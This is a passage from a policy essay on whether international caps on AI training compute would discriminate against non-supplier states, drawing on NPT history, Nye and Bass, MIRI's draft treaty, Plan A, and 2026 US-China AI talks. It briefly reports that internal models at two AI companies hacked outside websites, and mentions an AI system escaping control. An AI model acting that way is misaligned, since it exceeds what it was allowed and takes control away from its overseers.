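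Only the Council can amend the treaty. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. All parties can attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything. The draft is less equal on this point than the NPT, where an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state.

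Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without the two leading powers, and that the treaty can respond faster to new technology if fewer governments have to agree. Council members would also pay for the regular budget. They leave the final membership to negotiation, and expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may join. That might admit South Korea or the Netherlands, but it offers little to Kenya.

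Even the other supplier states might object to the starting arrangement. The Dutch government, for example, would have no vote on whether ASML could sell one of its own machines. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly complains that Plan A treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, although all of them have leverage and would bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees.

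The United States and China have equal votes, but a veto is most useful to whoever prefers the status quo. Washington could block a lithography machine for a factory in Shanghai, and Beijing could block one for a factory in Arizona, because the rule also covers transfers within a party's borders. A deadlock would suit Washington better, since most existing factories supply American companies.

Plan A has even less procedure. In its scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how models might learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. In general, nations ban a practice if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe.

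*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that if other countries had a vote, their votes would be decisive only when Washington and Beijing disagreed, which is when neither would be willing to lose. One of Plan A's authors replied that he would welcome a better structure if somebody can devise one, and that even this kind of bargaining would improve on the present.

### A laboratory exempt from the cap

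Some advocates of caps want a single exception. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in a policy paper separate from their 2023 treaty, which does not mention the consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. The consortium would be run jointly by its member states and would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to exceed the cap.

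The consortium might give the world the benefits of advanced AI without a race, and no country would own the result. But it would replace the NPT's privileged states with a privileged institution, which is an improvement only if other states have a real share in running it. The laboratory would need experienced researchers and enormous numbers of chips. Most of both would have to come from the United States and China, which would give those two countries a great deal of influence whatever the charter's terms.

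The exemption for an international laboratory is also hard to reconcile with the reason for having a cap. If nobody knows how to build such systems safely, the laboratory doesn't know either. If a run is safe enough for the laboratory, other countries will ask why they may not do it themselves. A defender can answer that a laboratory without competitors could go slowly. That would lower the risk, but it is a strange basis for telling Indonesia that the danger justifies an absolute ban.

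MIRI's draft exempts no laboratory while its limits are in force. But Scher and colleagues list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the limits, so the argument over who runs that project would arise when states consider lifting them.

Goldstein and Salib propose a different joint laboratory, which they jokingly call OpenSeek. The United States and China would create it by merging two of their best companies, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek. Goldstein and Salib reject AI disarmament as "a nonstarter" because frontier models will bring wealth and medical progress as well as weapons, and a state that gives up the models loses all of these. OpenSeek would have no legal monopoly, but both governments would keep it ahead by giving it money and chips. Each country would get its own version of every model, and the two would split the compute for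 running the models roughly equally.

Neither superpower would then be behind the other. Every other country would be in a worse position than under an equal cap, because the two strongest developers would have joined forces with no limit on what they could train.

### Second place

In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib turned to a deal on "pacing", meaning an agreed slowdown, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

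The main concern is that equal caps could make unequal positions permanent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. In a race, one good Chinese model could erase that lead, but a cap meant to last for decades could preserve it for as long. The states behind China would have even more reason to object, because Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the next closest developer was probably a couple of years away.

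Commentators in Chinese state media already describe American talk of a slowdown in these terms. In a September 2026 letter, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down".

The views of experts chosen by a newspaper are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign. In its own comment, which Qi also reports, the foreign ministry was much vaguer and called for open and inclusive development. In any case, Amodei asked for more restrictions on China along with the slowdown, so the reaction to his letter does not show how Beijing would receive an equal cap.

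A tentative post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called alesziegler is more hopeful. He agrees that China is unlikely to accept a subordinate position, so he thinks any deal to pause would set an equal ceiling on both countries' capabilities. His view may differ less from Goldstein and Salib's than it appears, because a ceiling on capabilities lets the country that is behind catch up, while a cap on new training can hold it at its current level.

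### What would even things out

Defenders of equal caps have several remedies, and each deals with a different inequality.

| Remedy | What it evens out | What it leaves uneven | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cap (10²⁴ FLOP) | New training runs | Old models, chips to run them | Its largest projects |
| High cap (10²⁷ FLOP) | Old models, for states that can afford to match them | Chips and their supply | Its lead, after some years |
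| Published methods | Know-how | Chips and their supply | Trade secrets |
| Access to old models | Finished models | Chips to run them | Revenue, control over use |
| Equal split of chips | American and Chinese capacity | Everyone else's capacity | About 43 per cent of its chips |
| Grace periods and a fund | Cost and timing of compliance | The order of strength | Money |

A low cap helps latecomers more than it first appears to. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. At the launch price those chips cost $34 million, which most governments could afford. Brazil could therefore train a new model as large as any new model in California, but it could not match the models trained there before the cap.

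Raising the cap to 10²⁷ FLOP would allow that, but at a much higher price. By the same calculation, a run of that size would take nine and a half months on 100,000 H100s, and the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. China could afford this, but Brazil probably could not. A country that has so far managed 10²⁴ FLOP would also need four or five years to get there, even if its runs grew by a factor of four to five a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier runs up to 2024.

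Negotiators would have to choose between a low cap, which would make models trained before the cap a lasting advantage, and a high cap, which would let only wealthy rivals catch up.

Giving other countries access to the old models would avoid this choice. Goldstein and Salib observe that copying a model costs almost nothing and that one country's use doesn't interfere with another's, so a leader could quickly bring every country up to its level. They worry that the leader might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. A verified cap would reduce that risk, since the leader would need hidden chips to train the better model.

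However, an owner that shares a model loses sales and can no longer control what the recipients do with it. A compromise would let foreign governments use the model while it stayed on the owner's computers, but then the owner could cut them off.

Even with identical models, the seven-to-one ratio in chips would remain. If the United States and China pooled their shares of the world's compute, 72 and 10 per cent, and divided them equally, each would have 41. The United States would have to hand over 31 of its 72 points, about 43 per cent of its compute. China could instead buy enough chips to match the United States, but it would have to add six times its present stock. Goldstein and Salib call the equal split perhaps the most ambitious part of their plan, and these figures support that description.

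Friedman thinks Plan A is attractive to Beijing and unacceptable to Washington because it gives Chinese firms both the algorithms and the time to catch up. He argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. If he is right, the United States will not accept any remedy big enough to satisfy China.

That depends on how much Americans think they are giving up. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who expect China to win the race if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, when it had fewer. If Vagle is right, Washington could slow down, or share some research, at less risk than its politicians suppose. But if China is further behind than people think, it would also lose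 more from a cap that froze the current ranking. One of Plan A's authors says that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. A bargain may therefore be easiest while neither government is sure which side will fall behind.

### Grace periods

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can take unequal positions into account. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year got ten extra years to comply. Rich countries stopped producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ones, in 1996, and poorer countries did so in 2010, with limited exceptions. In 1990, governments agreed to set up a fund for the poorer countries' costs, which has paid out billions of dollars. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

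An AI treaty could easily copy the fund, paying for inspectors and for moving small clusters into monitored buildings at a trivial cost to the leading powers. A grace period is harder to copy. Damage to the ozone layer builds up with total emissions, so a few more years of CFCs from countries that used very little did limited harm. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, no country, however poor, can be given ten years to train above the limit.

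Grace periods could still apply to runs that everyone considers safe. If experts agreed that 10²⁵ FLOP was safe, the treaty could hold American and Chinese companies to 10²⁴ for some years while letting others go up to 10²⁵. This would narrow the gap in models a little and the gap in experience rather more, because people learn to train large models by training them.

The ozone treaty's voting rule may be the most useful part to borrow. If its parties cannot reach consensus on tightening the limits, they can tighten them by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose a change on the other. Under a similar rule for FLOP limits, the United States and China would lose their sole control over the treaty but keep their chips, models and engineers. They might accept the rule for the budget or for exemptions in medicine,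 but it's harder to imagine them letting other countries vote on how much compute they may use.

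## The case that unequal duties can be fair

The two views so far disagree about what equality requires, but both assume that a fair cap would be an equal one. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy under President Carter, did not think fairness required equality in the nuclear case. In his 1985 article "The Logic of Inequality", he defended the NPT's two classes of members. He wrote his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics* largely to work out whether he had been morally justified in what he did as an official.

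Nye's column in the Taipei Times (2005) gives a short version of the argument. It would be best if nobody had invented the bomb, but no treaty can undo that. If all states disarmed, some might cheat, and the successful cheats would probably be secretive authoritarian governments. If many more states armed, accidents would become likelier and crises harder to manage. A country that looked at the consequences impartially could therefore accept that some states have nuclear weapons and others don't, provided that:

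1. the weapons serve only self-defence;
2. the states that own them take special steps to make their use less likely;
3. the weapons help to preserve the independence of all states, and do not serve to build empires;
4. the arsenals shrink as political conditions permit.

He judged that the NPT came close to meeting these conditions.

In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, the political scientist Gary Bass (2020) attacks the opposing complaint, which he calls the argument from consistency: if they can have the bomb, why can't we? Taken alone, that demand is met equally well if everyone has the bomb or if nobody does. Mao seems to have accepted this, since soon after China's first test his government proposed to help Indonesia get nuclear weapons. Bass also points out that decent societies restrict dangerous things all the time, for example by allowing only licensed doctors to prescribe morphine.

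With compute, too, suppliers could end the discrimination by selling chips to everyone and capping nobody. That would be equal treatment, but the outcome would be much worse if large training runs are as dangerous as safety advocates believe.

### Would chip suppliers meet the conditions?

Self-defence roughly limits how many nuclear weapons a state needs, because once it can be sure of destroying an attacker, more warheads add little. Compute has no similar limit, because more of it keeps adding to a state's advantage. Most frontier training also has nothing to do with defence, since companies do it to sell products. And the American export rules are meant to secure technological superiority, which is far more than self-defence requires.

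The suppliers can claim some credit for making use less likely. The AI safety channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the better communication that Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, lists among his principles for avoiding nuclear war. But the condition assumes that owning the weapon is far less dangerous than using it. Nye saw the use of nuclear weapons, not their existence, as the greatest evil. A warhead can sit in a silo for forty years, but if MIRI is right, a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to use it, so a supplier could not make one safe by promising to keep it under guard. The condition carries over better to misuse, since a company can build a model that is good at cyberattacks and limit who gets to use it.

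To preserve other states' independence, a supplier would have to give them access to AI that it could not withdraw whenever they displeased it. The American rules of November 2026 instead penalize countries that tolerate evasion. Chinese companies have done more for other countries' independence by releasing models that anyone can download, though they have commercial reasons for this and could stop.

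The suppliers are furthest from meeting the last condition, since their stocks of chips are growing. This affects the total risk as well as fairness. Nye cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total chance over all time is about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 per cent. If it stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance over the first fifty years alone is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. So a privilege can be intolerable if it lasts, even if it would be tolerable while shrinking. Nobody knows the yearly risk from frontier training, but ever larger runs would presumably raise it unless safety methods improved faster.

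Nye's argument also assumes that the bomb already exists. Superintelligence doesn't yet, so the world is closer to its position in 1939. Nye thought that states debating the bomb that year might have agreed that all of them should get it or none should. He added that if they had known Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved Roosevelt's decision to build it first. An American official who expects China to build superintelligence regardless could reason the same way. But that reasoning works only if the first country to build superintelligence can control it, which MIRI doubts.

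### What 191 members prove

Defenders of unequal duties usually point to the NPT's membership. It grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975, according to Asterisk. Spencer (1985), in *NPT Review Conference Provides Forum For Peace by Member States*, counted 124 signatories by the summer of 1985. Membership now stands at 191, and only North Korea has announced that it is leaving. If the inequality made the treaty illegitimate, one would expect more states to have stayed out or left.

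States without nuclear weapons have a good reason to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it also restrains their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear weapons programmes. If either had built a bomb, the other would have been under great pressure to follow, and both would have ended up poorer and less safe. A treaty with inspections lets each country see that the other is holding back, even if the United States gives up no warheads. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty making the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

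A compute cap that exempted the suppliers would offer much less of this mutual protection. Indonesia has little to fear from a Malaysian frontier model, because Malaysia is nowhere near training one. The danger a cap is meant to prevent comes mostly from American and Chinese laboratories, so other countries need restraint from the United States and China, which an unequal cap would not require.

Membership is also poor evidence of consent. Many governments joined the NPT under pressure or in exchange for something. Asterisk describes the alliances as transactional, since a state had to give up its nuclear ambitions to get protection from NATO or the Soviet Union. Moscow suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its Warsaw Pact allies. The threat of sanctions and force backed the rules. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel attacked reactors in Iraq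 in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A government that joins in these circumstances has decided that membership is better than exclusion, but it may still think the terms unfair, as people often do when they buy from a monopoly.

Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty think it is unfair. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), quotes an Egyptian ambassador who said his region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". Some American conservatives dismiss such complaints as a cover for states that want the bomb, but Tannenwald replies that governments with no interest in the bomb also make them. South Korean leaders, for example, thought it deeply unfair that Washington let Japan but not South Korea reprocess nuclear fuel.

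Tannenwald thinks a treaty's members can tolerate unequal duties if there is a principled basis for them. In the NPT, she thinks, that basis was the promise that the inequality would end. As non-nuclear states lose faith in the promise, they mostly stay in the treaty but refuse to do more for it. For instance, they have resisted tougher inspections because the burden would fall mainly on them.

The NPT can survive that sort of grudging membership because its central rule never changes. A compute cap would be harder to sustain because governments would have to lower the limit every few years as algorithms improved, and each time they would need the cooperation that resentful members withhold.

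### Duties in proportion to risk

In his column, Nye argues that North Korea or Iran could choose for itself to run the risks of having nuclear weapons if those risks fell only on its own people. Because they also fall on others, he thinks those others "are justified in rejecting the risks".

Nye made this argument against new nuclear powers, but it applies just as well to a training run in Texas. If the run could end in a catastrophe for everyone, Indonesians bear part of the risk and may object to it. On this argument, duties should increase with the risk someone creates, so whoever trains the largest models should accept the strictest limits and the most inspections. Bass reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. He proposes a strict standard for any state that wants them, finds that the existing nuclear powers often fail it, and says those powers owe the rest of the world responsible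 handling of their weapons and work towards disarmament.

NPT inspections fall mainly on non-nuclear states, which must open all their nuclear facilities, while the nuclear powers volunteer a few. If inspectors under a compute cap divided their time in proportion to each country's compute, they would spend nearly three-quarters of it in the United States.

A leading developer might answer that risk depends on skill as well as size, and that its experienced staff are less likely to have an accident than a newcomer's. Nye makes a comparable point about new nuclear powers, some of which are in regions with more civil wars and weaker civilian control of the military. The claim may be true, but the difference in skill would have to be large to offset the American lead in compute. The United States has about four times as much compute as all countries other than China combined. If risk rises in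 proportion to compute, each American chip would have to carry less than a quarter of the risk of a chip in those countries for the United States to pose the smaller total risk. The developer would also have to show inspectors why its runs were safer, so its argument gives little reason for fewer inspections.

Strong states that are given heavier duties can claim discrimination too. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries to cut emissions without new commitments from developing ones in the same period.

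### China as the main inspector

A single rule could impose very unequal duties if one state held most of the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart imagine that the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. Monitoring in that scenario goes mostly one way, with China checking on the United States.

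The scenario is imaginary, but the American share is not far above the 72 per cent in the customs estimate. If each country could send inspectors to the other's data centres to count the chips and install cameras, with visits in proportion to the chips there, Chinese inspectors in American buildings would make about seven of every eight visits at the present ratio of about seven to one. The treaty would apply the same rule to both countries, and the United States would bear more of the burden because it has more chips. On inspections, then, an equal rule would have much the same result as duties in proportion to risk.

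Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating compute, for example through export controls, makes chips easier to track because fewer governments have to cooperate. A country like Brazil then goes without chips to make inspection easier. It might accept this more readily if the country that kept the chips also opened them to the most scrutiny.

But Brazil would still depend on Chinese inspectors, who would be looking for threats to China. If Beijing and Washington agreed to overlook each other's violations, nobody else would find out. Third countries would therefore want inspectors of their own, or at least a say in choosing them.

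The same report also says the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through strict export controls and very strong security around its models, because it could then control frontier development through its own laws. With no foreign inspectors, other countries would have only Washington's word that the lead was in safe hands.

### Who judges the conditions

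This is also the most serious problem with Nye's conditions. He does not say who decides whether a purpose is defensive or when political conditions permit a reduction. In practice the nuclear powers decide for themselves, whereas a doctor who prescribes morphine holds a licence that somebody else issued and can revoke. Nye wrote in the same column that Article VI did not require prompt disarmament unless it would enhance stability, and that the conditions for this did not yet exist. He may have been right, but he was a former American official judging American conduct.

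Nye's own standard seems to require an outside judge, since he counts "procedures for protecting impartiality" among his tests of sound moral reasoning. Tannenwald points out that the NPT has no body that monitors disarmament the way the IAEA monitors non-proliferation. Non-nuclear states regularly propose one, and the nuclear powers reject it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, shows what can happen when privileged states apply their own rules. It was formed largely in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. In 2008, it exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states outside the NPT. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted customers for its nuclear industry and closer ties with India. Pakistan asked for the same exception, did not get it, and then blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear bombs,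 citing the "discriminatory waiver".

An independent panel, with most members chosen by states without an exemption, could help where the conditions are measurable. Suppose a treaty let the suppliers train with up to 10²⁶ FLOP in its first year, held everyone else to 10²⁴, and halved the suppliers' ceiling every year. The ceilings would meet in about seven years. Each year the panel could report whether the suppliers had kept to the schedule and whether they had cut off any country that was following the rules, without needing to judge anyone's motives.

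The treaty could also make the exemption expire unless the states without one voted to renew it. The NPT once had something like this, because it originally ran for only 25 years. When its members met in 1995 to decide on an extension, a majority was legally enough. But the Acronym Institute reports that even Western governments that were content with a majority wanted the largest one they could get, to make the norm more legitimate. This gave the non-nuclear states leverage, because they could withhold their support. According to *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy on the extension, those who wanted to make it conditional on progress towards disarmament were "decisively defeated". The non-nuclear states lost that leverage when the treaty became permanent.

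A panel would depend on the suppliers for much of its information and many of its experts, and it could not force them to act on its findings. It could also do little with conditions that are matters of judgement. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether threatening or using nuclear weapons was lawful. As Bass recounts, the judges split seven to seven on whether it would generally violate humanitarian law, and the president's casting vote decided that it would. But they could not say whether it would be unlawful for a state acting in self-defence with its survival at stake. If governments asked a panel whether political conditions allowed a supplier to give up its exemption, its members would probably split similarly.

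## The case that supplier states would not accept or keep a cap

An equal cap can't answer the charge of discrimination if the United States and China refuse to sign it, or sign it and then leave. Sceptics expect one or the other. They mostly accept that advanced AI could be dangerous and that both governments have reason to fear it. But they doubt that a shared fear is enough for two rivals to find terms that each prefers to no deal, and will still prefer ten years later.

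### Why a shared danger may not be enough

In his July 2026 critique of Plan A, Friedman objects that the plan mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. He therefore argues that terms that let China catch up would fail in Washington, and terms that preserved the American lead would fail in Beijing.

Fear of the same catastrophe can help the two governments reach a deal, but only if both feel it strongly compared with the distance between their positions. Suppose they cared only about how many months' lead the United States would have under the deal, and that Washington would accept no less than six months and Beijing no more than three. No number satisfies both. If fear of an unrestrained race makes each give up one month, Washington wants at least five and Beijing will accept at most four, so there is still no deal. If each gives up two months, Washington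 will accept as few as four and Beijing as many as five, so any lead from four to five months would satisfy both.

Friedman adds that verification cannot produce a deal while one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. That seems slightly too strong. Washington wants a lead partly as insurance against secret Chinese training, and good inspections would let it accept a smaller one. But American officials also want the lead for its own sake, as the January export rule shows, and inspections cannot change that.

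Chinese leaders may also care about more than the size of a lead in months. Plan A predicts that the Communist Party will take superintelligence more seriously once the stakes become evident. Friedman replies that Party leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry they control to a stronger one inside an international consortium, which would expose their research and constrain their military.

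McGuire, who ran US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, is more pessimistic about Beijing. He wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in 2026. When the governments held their only AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China's leaders have had no fright like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until that crisis frightened them, and then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months.

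McGuire favours tighter export controls, so he has a reason to describe talks as futile without them. The diplomats' complaints in 2024 can also be read more sympathetically, as a sign that Beijing regarded the chip controls as the main dispute. But Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a similar account of Chinese thinking in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. He says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have left officials wary of any deal that might slow China down or fix it in second place. Goldstein and Salib also think China would refuse such a deal.

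McGuire proposes to win China's agreement to limits by widening the American lead. He thinks much tighter controls could extend that lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that Beijing would then accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on American models. (Goldstein and Salib would also use chip supply as pressure.) But a United States two years ahead would have less reason to limit itself at all.

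*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes the objection that Beijing would see no need for a deal. China is only months behind in AI and leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, so it may not feel that it is losing. One Plan A author replied that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. He conceded that if China caught up, his argument for why it would sign would be much weaker, but said that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal.

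This is a fair answer to the claim that neither side could ever be interested, but it doesn't show that both would be willing to negotiate at the same time. It also suggests a problem after signing, since a country that overtakes its rival under the treaty has a new reason to leave.

### Keeping a cap for ten years

According to Friedman, even Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to happen, with individual estimates of between 3 and 15 per cent. He also reports that their analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent.

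If the 52 per cent chance of a deal lasting ten years in good order is conditional on the agreement having come into force, it can be multiplied by the 3 to 15 per cent chance of a deal happening. The chance that a deal both happens and lasts is then between 0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6 per cent and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 7.8 per cent.

A failure rate of 48 per cent over ten years is about 6 per cent a year. MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last for decades. At the same rate, an agreement would have about a 14 per cent chance (0.52³) of lasting thirty years. This is only a rough guide, because the rate might fall as the inspectors and governments got used to each other, or rise as better algorithms made cheating easier.

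Plan A could be the best option available even if its odds are 3 per cent. But a president deciding whether to halt American training would surely want to know that the people proposing the plan think the deal is about as likely to break down as to last.

Friedman argues that such breakdowns happen because monitoring can establish whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. American politics would create many opportunities to reconsider a cap. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, courts hear claims about property, and state governments influence energy and construction. A formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so if all hundred senators vote, 34 can block it.

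A president can adopt a policy without the Senate, but the next president can then undo it the same way. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not limit them. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

Friedman complains that Plan A gives each country the strengths of both, with the United States suddenly acquiring Chinese-style command over industry and China acquiring American-style openness to auditors. Events in 2026 somewhat weakened his point about the United States. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how the Trump administration, despite its dislike of regulation, built what amounts to a secret licensing system for frontier models within a few months. The administration applied export controls to Anthropic's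 Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

So an alarmed administration can restrain private laboratories quickly, without waiting for Congress. But the administration restricted the release of finished models and left the companies free to train bigger ones. It calls its framework voluntary and has not published it, so no foreign government can tell what the rules are or whether they still apply.

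### What the laboratories asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Both paused training new models, strengthened their safeguards, and then largely resumed.

That summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. They were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories did not define a method of pacing, and none of them promised to stop at any number of FLOP.

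The companies were no more specific. As the Center for American Progress recounts, Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote about coordinating to slow future development "as needed". Neither company began a formal pause. In his September letter, Dario Amodei went further in tone by calling on AI companies to slow down, but he did not commit even Anthropic to a ceiling on training.

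These are offers to slow down if others do. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals, so the condition is understandable. Companies might also break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products, which may be why Anthropic wants the mechanism to be "lawful". Either way, the companies need a government to act.

The calls weaken one excuse for refusing a cap, because American officials can no longer say the whole industry would oppose any slowdown. But in the same letter Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, which would do little to reassure Beijing.

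### What the two governments agreed

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. So when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after the September summit, it meant talks about AI in general, not about the smarter-than-human systems that MIRI wants to prevent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's announcement calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

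*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither passage covers the size of training runs.

The channel could still be useful if an AI system escaped control and one government needed to warn the other. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By 17 November, neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

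Expectations for the November exchange were also modest. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow development. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, that set out a Chinese agenda: common definitions of serious risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a bigger role for other countries. The reporting item was the toughest, since it called for consequences when a government fails to report, but the agenda did not include a proposal to limit training.

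It is unclear whether officials held that session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri dated 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month. If it took place, neither government seems to have published a result.

The presidents themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Besides the vague "minimum guardrails", they agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. This goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably remain the only military field in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. They have now promised more than he expected, but it is hard to know whether they will keep the promise, because Bessent described no way of checking. An army could also keep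 it while using a model of any size, so the promise does not cap training.

### What the leaders say about slowing down

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish for "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "globalist", he was objecting specifically to international rules and left more room for American ones. A treaty that capped training would be unwelcome on either version, and he added that the United States would not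 allow such controls.

Bessent's position is more conditional. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Read optimistically, this means Washington might pause if Beijing did. But AsiaOne reports that after Shenzhen he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A pause on equal terms would put that lead at risk.

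Chinese officials sound more willing, but they have not offered a limit either. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "always under human control". In September his government called dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but neither statement would require a Chinese laboratory to cancel a training run.

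A post by the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks was more concrete, and many observers took it as a signal of Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two sides distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". The second condition is the discrimination charge as China, or at least its state television, puts it. It suggests that Beijing would immediately reject a cap that exempted American firms.

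The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already done most of what the second condition requires. The administration's framework restricts American models more than Chinese ones because it exempts Chinese models that anyone can download. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This is a good answer to a complaint about disclosure and audits, which CCTV mostly discussed, but it doesn't show that either country would accept a common limit on training.

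The think tank also gives a reason Beijing might want a cap. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule, and Party leaders probably think it is more likely to come from an American laboratory rushing to release a model than from a Chinese company they can supervise. If so, Beijing has a selfish motive for limiting American training, and might accept limits on its own in return. This is informed guesswork, because Party leaders are secretive.

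### What would make a promise credible

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can accept a loss at the start that a bluffer would not accept, or it can arrange to suffer one if it later backs down. A compute cap would also need a law that binds successors, because it would have to outlast whoever signed it.

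#### A visible cost

Neither government has yet accepted a loss to limit training. When Washington took Anthropic's models off the market, the company lost weeks of sales but could continue training. The companies' pauses in July stopped some training, but only briefly, and the government didn't order them.

China is making a different kind of sacrifice. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can get with a licence, because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Forgoing good foreign chips for worse domestic ones shows that China means to be independent. If anything, that makes a promise to live under a treaty run jointly with Washington less believable.

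#### A law that binds successors

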